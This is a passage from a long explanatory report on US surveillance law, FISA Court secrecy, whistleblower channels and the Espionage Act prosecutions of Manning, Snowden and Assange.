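The Verizon order gave the ACLU the kind of proof that Amnesty had lacked, because the ACLU was a customer of the company named in it. The ACLU sued within a week of The Guardian's article. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (May 2015), the appeals court in New York held that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that the public and many legislators could not see. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional,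 and it let the collection continue for a few weeks because Section 215 was about to expire.

Plaintiffs' standing to sue still depended on exactly what had leaked. In August 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned Leon's ruling against the programme. The plaintiffs in that case used Verizon Wireless, but the leaked order named Verizon Business Network Services, a different part of the company.

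Officials defending the programme in 2013 cited the case of Basaaly Moalin as a success. Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, and three other men had been convicted of sending or agreeing to send $10,900 to Somalia for the armed group al-Shabaab. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the federal appeals court in California held that the programme's collection of phone records had broken the law and might well have violated the Constitution. It still upheld the convictions, because the records had not tainted the trial evidence. The judges added that the classified evidence did not support any different impression officials had given the public of the records' role.

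### The USA FREEDOM Act

Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and Congress revived it the next day in the USA FREEDOM Act. The new law banned bulk collection by requiring each request for records to include a "specific selection term", such as a person or phone number. The phone companies kept the data, and the NSA could ask for records up to two contacts away from an approved number. The agency stopped using this system in 2019, after companies sent it records it had no right to receive. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it.

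Two other changes dealt with the court. The first was a panel of at least five outside advisers with security clearances, some of them experts in privacy law. Twelve people had joined by 2023, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group. The court must appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment not appropriate. Had the panel existed in 2006, an adviser could have raised the objections to the relevance theory with the judges. But the advisers do not represent the people under surveillance, and the court decides when it needs them.

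The second change, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to review each opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and release as much of it as practicable. The director can black out passages or withhold an entire opinion for national security reasons. If the director withholds an entire opinion, the attorney general must write a public summary of the legal interpretation. In 2024 Congress added a 180-day deadline, counted from the start of the review.

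This has produced disclosures, including some that embarrass the government. In July 2025 ODNI (2025) released an opinion in which the court had refused to allow a surveillance technique because it did not meet the law's requirements. In 2016 the ACLU had asked the FISA Court for its major opinions from September 2001 onwards, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The ACLU told the court that the government did not think the duty covered anything issued before June 2015, which leaves out the years when the court approved the bulk programmes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

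### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court issued an opinion on Section 702 that the public still could not read eight months later. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported that the court had approved the surveillance until March 2027. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter on 13 April that the court had also found "major compliance problems" affecting Americans' constitutional rights. He said the administration had not fixed them and was considering an appeal.

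The rest of what is known comes from press reports, which the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises. The problems concern software that filters Section 702 data. Analysts can use a filter to pick out an American's messages without entering a formal search, so the agencies did not log or audit this filtering as a search. The court's March 2025 opinion had described such a tool at the FBI, and the Justice Department said it had switched that tool off. The 2026 opinion reportedly found that the FBI was using another, and that the NSA and CIA were using similar ones.

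The figure of 278,000 improper FBI searches comes from an April 2022 ruling, which the government published in May 2023. Some accounts wrongly attribute it to the 2026 opinion.

Senators from both parties asked for the new opinion. The Intercept (2026) reported that Wyden obtained a promise of help during a dispute over extending Section 702. On 1 May, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, asked the director and the acting attorney general to release the opinion within 15 days. Wyden (2026) wrote to senators on 3 June that the administration had refused.

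The legal deadline for declassifying the opinion came next. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, put it at 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. Strictly, the 180 days run from the start of the review, and the government has not said when that was. But in a letter published by Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, the senators said the review was already under way. If they were right, the deadline passed no later than 28 October.

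The process worked the year before, when the court issued its previous Section 702 approval on 18 March 2025 and ODNI (2025) published it 178 days later, on 12 September. The law has no penalty for missing the deadline, so someone has to sue to enforce it. EPIC asked for the 2026 opinion in October, received no answer and sued on 24 November. EPIC says the court's order is now the only legal basis for the programme, because Section 702 itself has lapsed.

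The March opinion is only partly an example of secret law, because its main reported finding is that agencies broke public rules. Wyden has complained about something closer to the phone-records case. In *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, the security expert Schneier (2026) drew attention to a Senate speech in which Wyden described "another example of secret law" affecting Americans' privacy. Wyden said he had asked several administrations to declassify it and that the public would be "stunned" when they did, a word he had also used in 2011.

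Sources told Mother Jones that he was referring to a classified opinion other than the March one, which some news reports had assumed he meant. His April letter also treats the two as separate. Members of Congress and cleared staff can read his classified description of it, but they cannot tell voters what it contains. Nobody outside the government can judge whether the interpretation is as serious as he suggests, though he was right about Section 215.

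## Had reporting inside the government worked before Snowden?

Before 2013, intelligence workers had official ways to report wrongdoing, and some used them. In the best-known case at the NSA, Pentagon auditors largely supported a complaint about a costly programme, but the agency kept the programme going, and the FBI later searched the homes of the people who had complained.

### The official routes

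The main whistleblower law for federal employees, passed in 1989, excludes intelligence staff. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the separate rules that apply to them.

The first was a 1998 law that created a procedure for taking an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress about intelligence activities, but not disagreements over policy. An employee or contractor first files a complaint with the agency's inspector general, an internal official who audits and investigates the agency. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible and send it to the head of the agency, who has seven more to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the worker can go to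 the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, despite its name, contained no specific protection against punishment. A 2010 law created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies and banned reprisals for complaints to that office, though only in general terms. According to *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012), President Obama issued a directive, PPD-19, in October 2012 because Congress had still not extended the 1989 Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence staff.

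In spring 2013 an NSA worker had these choices:

| Where to report | Protection for an employee | Protection for a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | PPD-19 banned reprisals | PPD-19 did not mention contractors |
| General counsel | None under PPD-19, unless the agency had chosen that office to receive complaints | None specific |
| NSA or Pentagon inspector general | PPD-19 banned reprisals | The 1998 procedure, without specific protection |
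| Inspector general for all the agencies | PPD-19 and the 2010 law | The general ban in the 2010 law |
| Congressional intelligence committees | PPD-19, if the employee followed the 1998 procedure | The 1998 procedure, without specific protection |

Even for employees, PPD-19 was weak. The White House directive, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), let inspectors general recommend reinstatement or back pay, but the agency head only had to consider the recommendation. An employee could then ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review, but the panel could also only make recommendations. The directive created no right that anyone could enforce in court.

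Obama's whistleblower order also gave agencies 270 days to set up review procedures, which would cover only later reprisals. That deadline fell on 7 July 2013, a month after the first Snowden articles. In August Obama said he had signed the order protecting intelligence whistleblowers "well before Mr. Snowden leaked this information", as the Whistleblowers Blog's *Where We Stand on President Obama's Policy Directive on National Security Whistleblowers* noted. He was right about the date, but the order did little for contractors such as Snowden.

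### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s the NSA struggled to process the growing volume of internet traffic. A small team that included William Binney, a mathematician, and Ed Loomis, a computer scientist, built a system called ThinThread for a few million dollars. It sorted data as it arrived instead of storing everything, and its designers said it encrypted Americans' identities until a court approved access. Kirk Wiebe, an analyst, promoted it within the agency. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, chose a much larger project, Trailblazer, which private companies would build.

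Binney, Wiebe and Loomis retired in October 2001. Binney says the NSA had begun using parts of ThinThread to spy on Americans without the privacy protections. In September 2002 the three men complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, who oversees the NSA because it belongs to the Defense Department. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA's budget for the House Intelligence Committee, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, had already gone to senior NSA officials and to members and staff of Congress, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). He now backed the complaint and asked the inspector general's office to keep his name secret.

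The complaint alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money, that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent needs, and that it had altered or suppressed studies. The inspector general's office took more than two years to report. Censors redacted most of the public version of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), but the main conclusions are readable. The auditors found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and that its approach might produce "a less capable long-term" system that would cost more and take longer, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*. Many interviewees had asked the auditors not to name them because they feared reprisal.

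NSA management rejected two of the auditors' recommendations and accepted the others only in part. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most estimates. None of the audit was public until June 2011.

The complaint partly succeeded as a complaint about waste, because the auditors took it seriously and the complainants turned out to be right. It was a weak test of how a complaint about illegal surveillance would be handled, since the readable allegations concern money and management. Roark separately raised the NSA's new warrantless surveillance of Americans. By her account, she warned senior staff of the House Intelligence Committee and then Hayden. But the committee's leaders already knew about the programme, and it continued.

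### The searches and Drake's prosecution

In December 2005 The New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance, and the FBI began looking for its sources. On 26 July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. Binney says one agent pointed a gun at him as he came out of the shower. The government never charged any of the four. Agents searched Drake's home in November 2007.

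Prosecutors charged Drake in April 2010 with ten crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison. Five charges accused him of keeping secret documents in violation of the Espionage Act, and the others were obstruction and lying to the FBI. Most of those documents were connected with his help for the Pentagon audit, according to the Project On Government Oversight. The case collapsed in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and he never got his government career back.

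Drake had also gone outside the official channels. In 2006 he began giving a Baltimore Sun reporter information about the NSA's management, though he said none of it was classified. His prosecution therefore doesn't prove that the government punished him for the complaint. The Pentagon inspector general's office later agreed that he was a whistleblower but found no evidence that NSA officials had pursued him for it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence in NSA whistle-blower case*. Drake's lawyer, Jesselyn Radack, called that inquiry a "pathetic, anaemic excuse for an investigation" in the same newspaper's *Whistleblowers lack protection from US spy agencies, lawyer says*.

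The searches are harder to explain away. While investigating a newspaper leak, the FBI searched the homes of all four people who had filed the complaint and of the official who had secretly supported it.

### John Crane's allegation

John Crane, an assistant inspector general whom the Pentagon had dismissed in 2013, offered one possible explanation when he went public in May 2016. According to The Intercept, he alleged that former colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied about it to a judge.

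The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower complaints, had already found a "substantial likelihood" that officials had broken laws or rules over the documents. It referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general in March 2016. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Officials Now Under Justice Department Probe* (2016) named the accused officials as Henry Shelley, general counsel of the Pentagon inspector general's office, and Lynne Halbrooks, a former acting inspector general there.

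Two years later the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that the Pentagon office had improperly destroyed documents from the audit. The Special Counsel called the findings reasonable and closed the case in September 2018, despite some concern about how the office had preserved its records. Shelley said the outcome vindicated him, while Crane accused the investigators of protecting other inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018).

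That weakened Crane's charge about the documents but did not settle his more important charge, that someone gave Drake's name to prosecutors. The published findings concern only destroyed records and false statements about them. Crane was in a position to know, but he is the only named witness, and he was in a dispute with the office that had dismissed him.

An NSA worker in 2013 would not have known about Crane's allegation but could easily have read about the searches and the prosecution. Snowden had read about them, and he has said that he would not have acted as he did without Drake's example.

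### What Snowden told his colleagues and the NSA

Snowden also says he tried to raise his concerns internally. In December 2013 he told Gellman that he had taken them to four superiors in October 2012, and had shown those superiors and 15 other colleagues a map of how much data the NSA collected from each country. In March 2014 he told the European Parliament that he had reported the programmes to "more than 10 distinct officials". In May he told NBC that he had also written to the agency's lawyers and had been told, more or less, to stop asking questions.

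The NSA responded by releasing one email, which Snowden had sent to its general counsel's office on 5 April 2013. He asked whether a training course was wrong to list federal laws and presidential executive orders at the same level of authority, since he understood that an order could not override a law. A lawyer replied three days later, agreeing with him and inviting him to call (NSA, 2014). She later told investigators that he never did.

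The question mattered because the agency collected so much abroad under an executive order. But Snowden did not mention any programme in the email or say that anyone had broken the law. He had also been copying files since the previous summer and had already contacted Greenwald and Poitras, so the email can't have been an attempt to use official channels before turning to journalists.

Internal records show that the NSA was less certain than its public statements suggested. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* reported that an official refused to give "100% assurance" that no other messages existed. The article was based on more than 800 pages that the outlet obtained by suing. Litt, the intelligence director's chief lawyer, at first doubted that the email would "prove him a liar", but changed his mind within two hours. Five days after the release, a senior official apologised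 to the NSA's director for not having told him everything about Snowden's contacts with staff.

One missing detail was an in-person conversation. *NSA's Curious Goal Post Moving on Snowden's Complaints* (emptywheel, 2016) quotes a trainer who recalled that Snowden came to her desk between 5 and 12 April 2013 to ask about the Section 702 course. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that he had failed the Section 702 test and had complained that it was rigged. In its longer review, the committee acknowledged that he had contacted an internal oversight office, but said he had asked about his own difficulty understanding the safeguards.

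Some of Snowden's colleagues told investigators that he had discussed privacy and the Constitution, and emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016) cites a passage in the House review in which co-workers recalled him saying that the government had overreached. The NSA did not count these conversations as complaints because nobody remembered him naming a programme. Its witnesses had reason to be cautious, since anyone who admitted hearing a specific warning would have had to explain why they did nothing. Even so, Snowden has named none of the officials he says he told and has produced no messages, although he took a very large number of other files.

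Snowden knew how to reach an inspector general. In November 2006, less than three months after joining the CIA, he asked its inspector general for advice because he felt his supervisor was treating him unfairly. He also complained about the training and retention of technical staff. The House committee found no record that he ever took a concern about surveillance to an oversight official, and the evidence supports that finding. He probably voiced his views on surveillance to people around him, but he does not seem to have made a formal complaint about it.

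### Manning and the Iraqi pamphlet

Manning's one known complaint concerned the detention of 15 people by the Iraqi Federal Police. In her court statement, Manning said that a battalion reported on 27 February 2010 that the police had detained them for printing "anti-Iraqi literature", and an officer told her to find out who the "bad guys" were. She said she found no links to militias and asked an interpreter to translate the pamphlet, which turned out to be a scholarly criticism of corruption in Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government.

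Manning took this to the officer in charge, who, she said, told her to "drop it" and help the police find more of the print shops. She then complained to other analysts and to the sergeant who ran her section. Some sympathised, but none acted. Fearing that the police would torture the prisoners, she sent the papers to WikiLeaks on 5 March, three days after receiving the assignment.

She told Adrian Lamo much the same story in May 2010 and said it had changed how she saw the world more than anything else. But by her own dates she had uploaded the war reports a month before the incident, so it cannot explain her first and largest military disclosure. She also raised the matter only within her own section. A separate law allowed members of the armed forces to write to an inspector general or any member of Congress and banned reprisals against them. But the law had no procedure for handling classified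 information, and a complaint might not have reached anyone in time to help the prisoners.

### Would Congress have listened to Snowden?

The House committee says that it routinely receives complaints from contractors, that Snowden could have complained to it, and that laws in force at the time protected him. A procedure did exist, but the committee overstates the protection. DeVine found that contractors had no specific safeguards against reprisal until 2018. Snowden was therefore mostly right that the law would not have protected him from losing his job, but he was wrong if he meant that he had no lawful way to report.

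A complaint about the NSA's collection of phone records would probably have failed. The FISA Court had approved the programme repeatedly, so an inspector general could easily have concluded that it was legal. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general at the time, said in 2014 that his office could have explained to Snowden "his misperceptions". Senator Ron Wyden and the other members of the intelligence committees already knew about the programme. The Constitution would have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had revealed it on the Senate floor, but he chose not to.

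The case for trying Congress is stronger for the NSA's spying abroad. In October 2013, responding to reports that the NSA had monitored allied leaders' phones, Dianne Feinstein said that the Senate Intelligence Committee had not been "satisfactorily informed" about some surveillance that had gone on for more than a decade. Feinstein chaired the committee and strongly defended the phone records programme. Snowden could have told the committee something new about such surveillance without giving anything to a journalist.

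Snowden could have used official channels to tell overseers about secret programmes and ask them to check whether the NSA was breaking the law, but he did not try them. No authorised route would have let him inform the public, so none would have worked if he wanted the public to decide whether bulk collection should continue.

### Protections since 2013

In 2014 Congress put most of PPD-19 into law and extended protection to complaints made directly to the intelligence committees or their members. The law still did not let employees challenge a retaliatory loss of clearance in court. Congress gave contractors specific protection against reprisals in January 2018, in the act that renewed Section 702. In 2026 ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections* still listed protections for employees, contractors and military personnel, none of which covers giving classified information to the press.

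In August 2019, an intelligence officer used the procedure for reaching Congress to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. But Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, missed the seven-day deadline for sending it to Congress. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity, so the law did not apply. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and Maguire sent it on 25 September. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

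Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. That closed one of the gaps, but the reform depends on inspectors general who can act independently. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

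In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had not reached Congress eight months after an intelligence official filed it. The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of delaying the security instructions needed to share it. Her office denied obstructing the complaint and called it baseless. Congressional leaders began reading a redacted version within days of the article.

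## How were Manning and Snowden prosecuted?

The US government charged both Manning and Snowden under the Espionage Act of 1917, which can be used to charge intelligence workers who take secrets to a journalist rather than to an inspector general or Congress. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013, but Snowden has never stood trial.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Most leak cases use Section 793 of the Act, which Mulligan and Elsea (2023), two lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. If the leak is a document, prosecutors must prove that it relates to the national defence and that the defendant willfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it. "Willfully" generally means knowing that the act is unlawful. If the defendant passed on the information in another form, such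 as by describing it over the phone, prosecutors must also prove that he had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. Another section covers giving secrets to foreign governments and carries penalties up to death.

Section 793 does not mention classification. Courts have required prosecutors to show that the government guarded the information closely and that its release could cause damage. A classification stamp is strong evidence of both. Prosecutors don't have to show that any harm occurred.

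A good motive is no defence to a charge of leaking secrets. Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet naval vessel to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* in the 1980s. He said he wanted the public to see the Soviet threat, while prosecutors said he wanted money and a job. The appeals court held in 1988 that his reasons didn't matter, because he knew the photographs were secret and sold them anyway. Judges usually keep arguments about motive from the jury. In September 2019, prosecutors asked a judge to bar such arguments from the trial of Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who had leaked documents on drone strikes. The prosecutors also wanted to stop the defence from telling jurors that Hale could go to prison, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Mulligan and Elsea found that no court has acquitted a leaker because the public interest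 justified the disclosure.

### Should public benefit be a defence?

The law professor Eugene Volokh defends the present rule in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Chelsea Manning Loses Wikileaks First Amendment Appeal*. He argues that people with clearances see secrets because they promised to keep them, so the government must be able to punish those who break the promise, whatever the moral merits of the leak. A practical argument for the rule is that one insider sees only part of what a disclosure could affect, and Manning and Snowden each handed over more files than they could have read closely. A trial about the value of a leak might also force the government to reveal more secrets to prove its case.

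The ACLU argued in Manning's appeal that the First Amendment requires courts to consider the public's interest in the information (Knight Institute, *Amicus Br. (ACLU), United States v. Manning*, 2016). Under the present rule, a jury hears that a document could damage the country but not that it exposed something unlawful. If Snowden were tried for revealing the phone records programme, he probably could not cite the 2015 ruling against it in his defence.

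Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School proposed a limited defence in 2014. It would cover people who reasonably believed they were exposing serious illegality or official failure, tried to limit the harm and told the public rather than a foreign government. Canada's secrecy law already has a public-interest defence, but a defendant must normally have reported the matter internally first. Snowden would probably fail that test, since nobody has found a formal complaint from him about surveillance.

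The proposal is persuasive for someone who leaks one document about one abuse. It would help Manning or Snowden less, because prosecutors choose which disclosures to charge. They could leave out the order for Verizon's phone records and charge Snowden for revealing that the NSA hacked Huawei, and he would have to justify that disclosure on its own.

### Manning's court-martial

Manning went to trial on 22 charges, eight of them under the Espionage Act. In February 2013 she pleaded guilty to ten lesser offences, which together carried up to 20 years. She had no plea agreement, and prosecutors pursued the more serious charges.

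The most serious charge against Manning was aiding the enemy, which can carry the death penalty, though prosecutors had said they would not seek it. They had to prove Manning actually knew that by giving files to WikiLeaks she was giving them to an enemy such as al-Qaeda. Part of their evidence was a 2008 Army report on whether terrorists might use the site. O'Brien recorded how the defence questioned that evidence on 10 June 2013. Logs showed that Manning's workstation had opened the report once, in December 2009, but not whether she had read it. An Army analyst agreed that the report's title ended in a question mark because the Army could not confirm the threat. The lead investigator said he had found no evidence that Manning wanted to help an enemy or that anyone had paid her.

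Manning very likely read the report, since she later sent it to WikiLeaks. But knowing that terrorists might visit a website is different from knowing that you are giving them information.

The charge of aiding the enemy worried journalists because, on the government's theory, any soldier who gave a newspaper military information could face life in prison if he knew an enemy such as al-Qaeda would read it. In January 2013 Judge Lind asked whether the government would have brought the same charge if Manning had gone to The New York Times, and a prosecutor answered, "Yes, ma'am." Lind let the charge go ahead but acquitted Manning of it on 30 July.

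Lind convicted Manning on 20 counts. Global Military Justice Reform's *The President's commutation power and the Manning case* (2018) lists them: six under the Espionage Act, five of stealing government property, one of computer fraud, one of wantonly causing intelligence to be published, five of breaking Army regulations and two of general disorder. Lind acquitted her of aiding the enemy and of two Espionage Act charges, though many accounts say she was acquitted only of aiding the enemy. One of the two Espionage Act charges concerned the Baghdad helicopter video, for which Lind accepted Manning's plea to a lesser military offence.

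At sentencing, Lind could consider both Manning's motives and the government's evidence of harm. Prosecutors asked for 60 years and the defence for no more than 25. On 21 August 2013, Lind sentenced Manning to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge.

### Unlawful treatment before the trial

From July 2010 to April 2011 the Marines held Manning at their jail in Quantico, Virginia, alone in a cell for about 23 hours a day. For much of that time her jailers ignored psychiatrists who advised relaxing the restrictions, and in March 2011 guards took away all her clothes at night.

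According to O'Brien's transcript of the ruling, Manning's lawyers asked Lind to dismiss the case or take ten days off the sentence for each day after 27 August 2010. The reduction would have been about six and a half years. The government conceded seven days. In January 2013, Lind ruled that some of the treatment was unlawful and gave Manning 112 days of credit, in addition to the ordinary credit for time already spent in custody.

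### The commutation and the appeals

President Obama commuted Manning's sentence on 17 January 2017 to time served plus 120 days. The next day he said that she had gone to trial, taken responsibility and "served a tough prison sentence", and that her term was disproportionate to those of other leakers. His defence secretary, Ash Carter, had advised against the commutation. Stimson (2017) argued in *Obama's Commutation of Manning Sentence Sends a Horrible Message to Service Personnel* that it would embolden people who wanted to harm the country. But the punishment was hardly lenient, since Manning had spent almost seven years in custody, longer than any earlier leaker to the press.

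The commutation left Manning's conviction and discharge in place. The general who reviewed the case had upheld the verdict and sentence in 2014 (MPR News, *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld*, 2014). In May 2018 the Army Court of Criminal Appeals set aside one count but upheld the rest. It held that Manning's training had told her what counted as national defence information, so the Act was not too vague to apply to her, and that she had no First Amendment right to disclose it. The judges were confident that Lind would have imposed at least 35 years without that count, according to The Washington Times (2018). Manning asked the highest military appeals court to review the case that August, but her conviction still stands. She had also sued in 2014 for treatment for gender dysphoria, and the Army approved hormone therapy the following February.

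In March 2019 Manning refused to testify before a federal grand jury that was investigating WikiLeaks. Prosecutors had given her immunity, but she said she had told the court-martial everything she knew and objected to secret grand juries on principle. A judge jailed her for contempt to make her testify, not to punish her for a crime. She got out in May when the grand jury's term ended, refused a second subpoena and went back to jail a week later. On 12 March 2020, the day after she attempted suicide, Judge Anthony Trenga released her because the grand jury no longer needed her. She had spent nearly a year in jail and owed $256,000 in fines, which supporters paid.

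### The case against Snowden

Federal prosecutors in Virginia filed a sealed complaint against Snowden on 14 June 2013 and unsealed it a week later. Two of its three charges are under the Espionage Act: giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and disclosing classified information about communications intelligence. The third is theft of government property. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors could add more in an indictment.

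The State Department cancelled Snowden's passport on 22 June. Hong Kong's government said it had no legal reason to stop him from leaving because the American request for his arrest was incomplete. He flew to Moscow on 23 June and spent almost six weeks in the airport before Russia gave him asylum.

Snowden says he was on his way to Ecuador and got stuck, and there is good evidence for this. Reporters photographed his empty seat on a flight to Havana on 24 June, and he asked more than 20 countries for asylum while he was at the airport. On 2 July several European governments closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, later wrote that he had warned Cuban officials not to take Snowden in.

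Critics reply that Snowden's passport was already invalid when he boarded in Hong Kong, but Snowden says he learned of the cancellation only after landing. Vladimir Putin also said in September 2013 that Snowden had met Russian diplomats in Hong Kong. Such a meeting could have been about asylum in Russia or about changing planes in Moscow. Snowden probably did not plan to stay in Russia, although he chose a route through it.

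Snowden's later stay in Russia is more of a choice. In July 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to Russia's justice minister that Snowden could have a passport to fly directly home, and promised that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty. Snowden has said he would return if he could argue to a jury that his disclosures served the public, which the Espionage Act does not allow. He became a permanent resident of Russia in 2020 and a citizen in 2022. Lenta.ru reported that his lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, says Snowden had no special privileges in the process. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens.

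The government has won one case against Snowden. When he published his memoir in September 2019, the Justice Department sued him for breaking his agreements to let the CIA and NSA review his writing first. A judge ruled against him that December and in 2020 awarded the government more than $5 million from the book and his paid speeches. The suit concerned his contracts, so it did not test the criminal charges. The money is hard to collect while he lives in Russia.

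Several presidents have received requests to pardon Snowden. In 2015 the Obama administration rejected a petition with more than 160,000 signatures, and in 2016 the ACLU, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch began another campaign. Obama said that November that he could not pardon someone who had not gone before a court. That was a policy rather than a legal limit, since President Ford had pardoned Richard Nixon before anyone charged him. Donald Trump said in August 2020 that he would look at a pardon, but left office without granting one. Tulsi Gabbard had called for the charges to be dropped when she was in Congress, but at her confirmation hearing to be Director of National Intelligence in January 2025 she would not promise to support clemency. No president had announced a pardon by autumn 2026.

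### How other leakers fared

Most of the outcomes below come from Mulligan and Elsea. The sentences of Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira came later.

| Person | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Schulte, CIA engineer | Hacking tools, to WikiLeaks | 40 years, partly for images of child abuse |
| Chelsea Manning | More than 700,000 documents, to WikiLeaks | 35 years, commuted after almost seven |
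| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Dozens of documents, to an online chat group | 15 years |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian election hacking, to The Intercept | 63 months |
| Donald Sachtleben, former FBI agent | A foiled bomb plot, to the Associated Press | 43 months |
| Jeffrey Sterling, CIA officer | An operation against Iran, to a New York Times reporter | 42 months |
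| John Kiriakou, CIA officer | A covert officer's name, to a reporter | 30 months |
| Stephen Kim, State Department analyst | North Korea's nuclear plans, to Fox News | 13 months |
| David Petraeus, general and CIA director | Notebooks, to his biographer | Two years' probation and a $100,000 fine |

Obama's point about proportion was correct at the time, since no civilian court had given anyone close to 35 years for a leak to the press. But nobody in those cases had leaked nearly as much as Manning, and Teixeira's 15-year sentence shows that a civilian judge can also be severe. Teixeira, however, had not gone to the press or claimed to be exposing wrongdoing.

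Petraeus's case is the hardest to explain by the seriousness of the secrets. His notebooks contained the names of covert officers, code words and notes of talks with the president, and he admitted lying to the FBI about them. Prosecutors let him plead guilty to removing classified material, a misdemeanour that then carried at most a year in prison. His biographer had a clearance, and her book did not publish the secrets. Still, Kim went to prison for telling a reporter about one intelligence report, and his lawyer, Abbe Lowell, complained that prosecutors had refused him the same deal partly because he had lied to the FBI.

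The comparison between Kim and Petraeus suggests that rank helped, although two cases can't prove it. It shows more clearly that the sentence depends heavily on which charge prosecutors accept in a plea deal. The table is therefore a poor guide to the sentence Snowden would get, since nobody knows what an indictment would contain or whether he would plead guilty.

### Assange and publishers

Unlike everyone in the table, Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, an Australian, had not promised to protect secrets. In 2019 American prosecutors charged him with 17 Espionage Act offences, three of them for publishing documents that named people who had helped the United States. The case was unusual because the government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets.

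Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024 to one count of conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose national defence documents. A judge on the Pacific island of Saipan sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a London prison, and he went home to Australia.

A guilty plea does not bind other courts, so it remains unclear whether the First Amendment would protect a newspaper in the same position. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, but several justices suggested that prosecutors could still charge them afterwards. In 2001 the court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded call because he played no part in recording it. Prosecutors could argue that Assange's case is different because of his alleged attempt to crack a password for Manning. But much of what he admitted,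 encouraging a source to send secret documents and publishing them, is close to what national security reporters do. Assange told the judge that he had believed the First Amendment protected him, but accepted that such a case would be difficult to win.

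## How much harm did the disclosures do?

A damage assessment is an official study of the harm a disclosure did or could do. American intelligence agencies carry them out under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 732* (2014), which covers "actual or potential damage". Analysts can estimate potential damage by reading the exposed files and asking what an enemy could do with them, but they can establish actual damage only by showing that an enemy learned something from the files, acted on it, and would not have done the same without them. Most of what officials have published about Manning and Snowden concerns potential damage.

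### The Pentagon's review of Manning's files

Within two days of the Afghan war logs' publication in July 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered Brigadier General Robert Carr to set up an Information Review Task Force. Its staff searched the files for tactics, intelligence sources and people their release might endanger. BuzzFeed News sued for the results and obtained more than 300 heavily redacted pages, which it described in *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*.

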